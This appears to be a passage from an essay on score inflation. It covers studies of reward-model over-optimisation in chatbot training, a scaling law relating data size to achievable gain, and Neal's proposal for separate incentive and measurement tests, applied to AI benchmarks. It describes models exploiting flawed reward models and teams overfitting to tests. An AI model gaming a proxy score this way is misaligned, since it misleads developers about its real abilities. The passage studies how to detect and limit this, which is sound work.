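Penalizing the model for diverging from the original during training didn't measurably improve the gold score it could reach at a given distance from the original. Larger chatbots got better gold scores overall, but those scores peaked at about the same distance, and the gap between the two scores was similar.

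Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the same curve fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Models trained this way tend to learn simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Other researchers have had some success in reducing over-optimisation with cautious scoring and with combinations of several reward models.

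When to stop optimising also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the allowed divergence. Once K is about as large as log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks harm. Increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which increases the achievable gain by only about 25%.

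They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The law fitted the best gold scores closely, but for the smallest reward model, a formula using log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a chatbot further, and no human judged the results.

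Benchmarks differ too much from reward models for these numbers to carry over. An optimiser can find bad answers that a reward model scores highly, but this is harder with a well-marked coding test. Still, the experiments support stopping early when a score is a poor guide to the target, and they show why a developer can't tell from the score itself when to stop. The developer needs occasional results from a broader test, and should stop when those level off, even if the leaderboard score is still rising.

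### Separate tests for incentives and measurement

Neal argues that schools use one test for two incompatible purposes. Reusing questions and keeping formats consistent makes scores comparable, but it also makes it easier for teachers to coach their pupils for the test. In many systems, at least a fifth of one year's questions reappear the next year.

Neal therefore proposes two systems. An ordinary, consistent test with no consequences for teachers would track what pupils know. A separate test would determine rewards, using new questions, not tried out in advance, in widely varying formats. Its scores would not be comparable between years, but he and Gadi Barlevy have shown that rewards don't require this. Schools can group pupils with similar earlier results and judge teachers by how their pupils rank within those groups at the end of the year.

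Each pupil's rank would be less reliable than a normal test score. Averaging over many pupils reduces the problem, although cautious teachers might want higher pay to accept the remaining risk. Neal compares the second test to a university exam with marks based on rank and new questions every year, so students can't prepare by memorising old papers.

If designers build the proposed huge public bank of questions under the usual strict guidelines, Neal expects coaches to work out those guidelines and teach to them. More varied questions would make this harder, but they would also make the results less useful for tracking progress.

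AI developers face less of a conflict because they can retest saved copies of old systems. They could rank candidate systems on a changing set of tasks and still compare the winner with its predecessor.

Separate tests would still be useful for monitoring abilities that the main score leaves out. A company could reward its teams for performance on varied coding tasks, while an independent group checked design, explanations and writing twice a year. This fails if executives start paying bonuses for the independent group's results. Ho and Polikoff describe even NAEP as low-stakes but not no-stakes, since people use its published results to judge states.

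Ranks are also unsuitable for some decisions. The best of five systems may still be too unreliable to release, and a ranking can stay the same while every system gets worse. Neal's second test also wouldn't cover everything schools should teach. For social and emotional development, he suggests that observers watch lessons and be required to rank the schools, so that they can't rate all of them above average.

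### Matching remedies to causes

Most real evaluations will need more than one of these remedies, because each leaves some causes of inflation in place.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy | What the remedy does not fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item overfitting | The gain shrinks on fresh items of the same kind and difficulty | Sealed pools, rotation, and limits on what developers learn from scores | Practice on that kind of item, and neglect of abilities outside the specification |
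| Dimensional narrowing | The gain holds on fresh items but fades on other topics, formats or settings | Samples from the whole target, unpredictable formats, or a narrower claim about what the score means | Leaked answers, and abilities that nobody thought to include |
| Crowding-out | Unmeasured abilities end up below those of a comparison system, even if they improved | Less weight on the score, earlier stopping, or a score that includes the neglected abilities | Leaked answers, and people reading a narrow score as a broad one |
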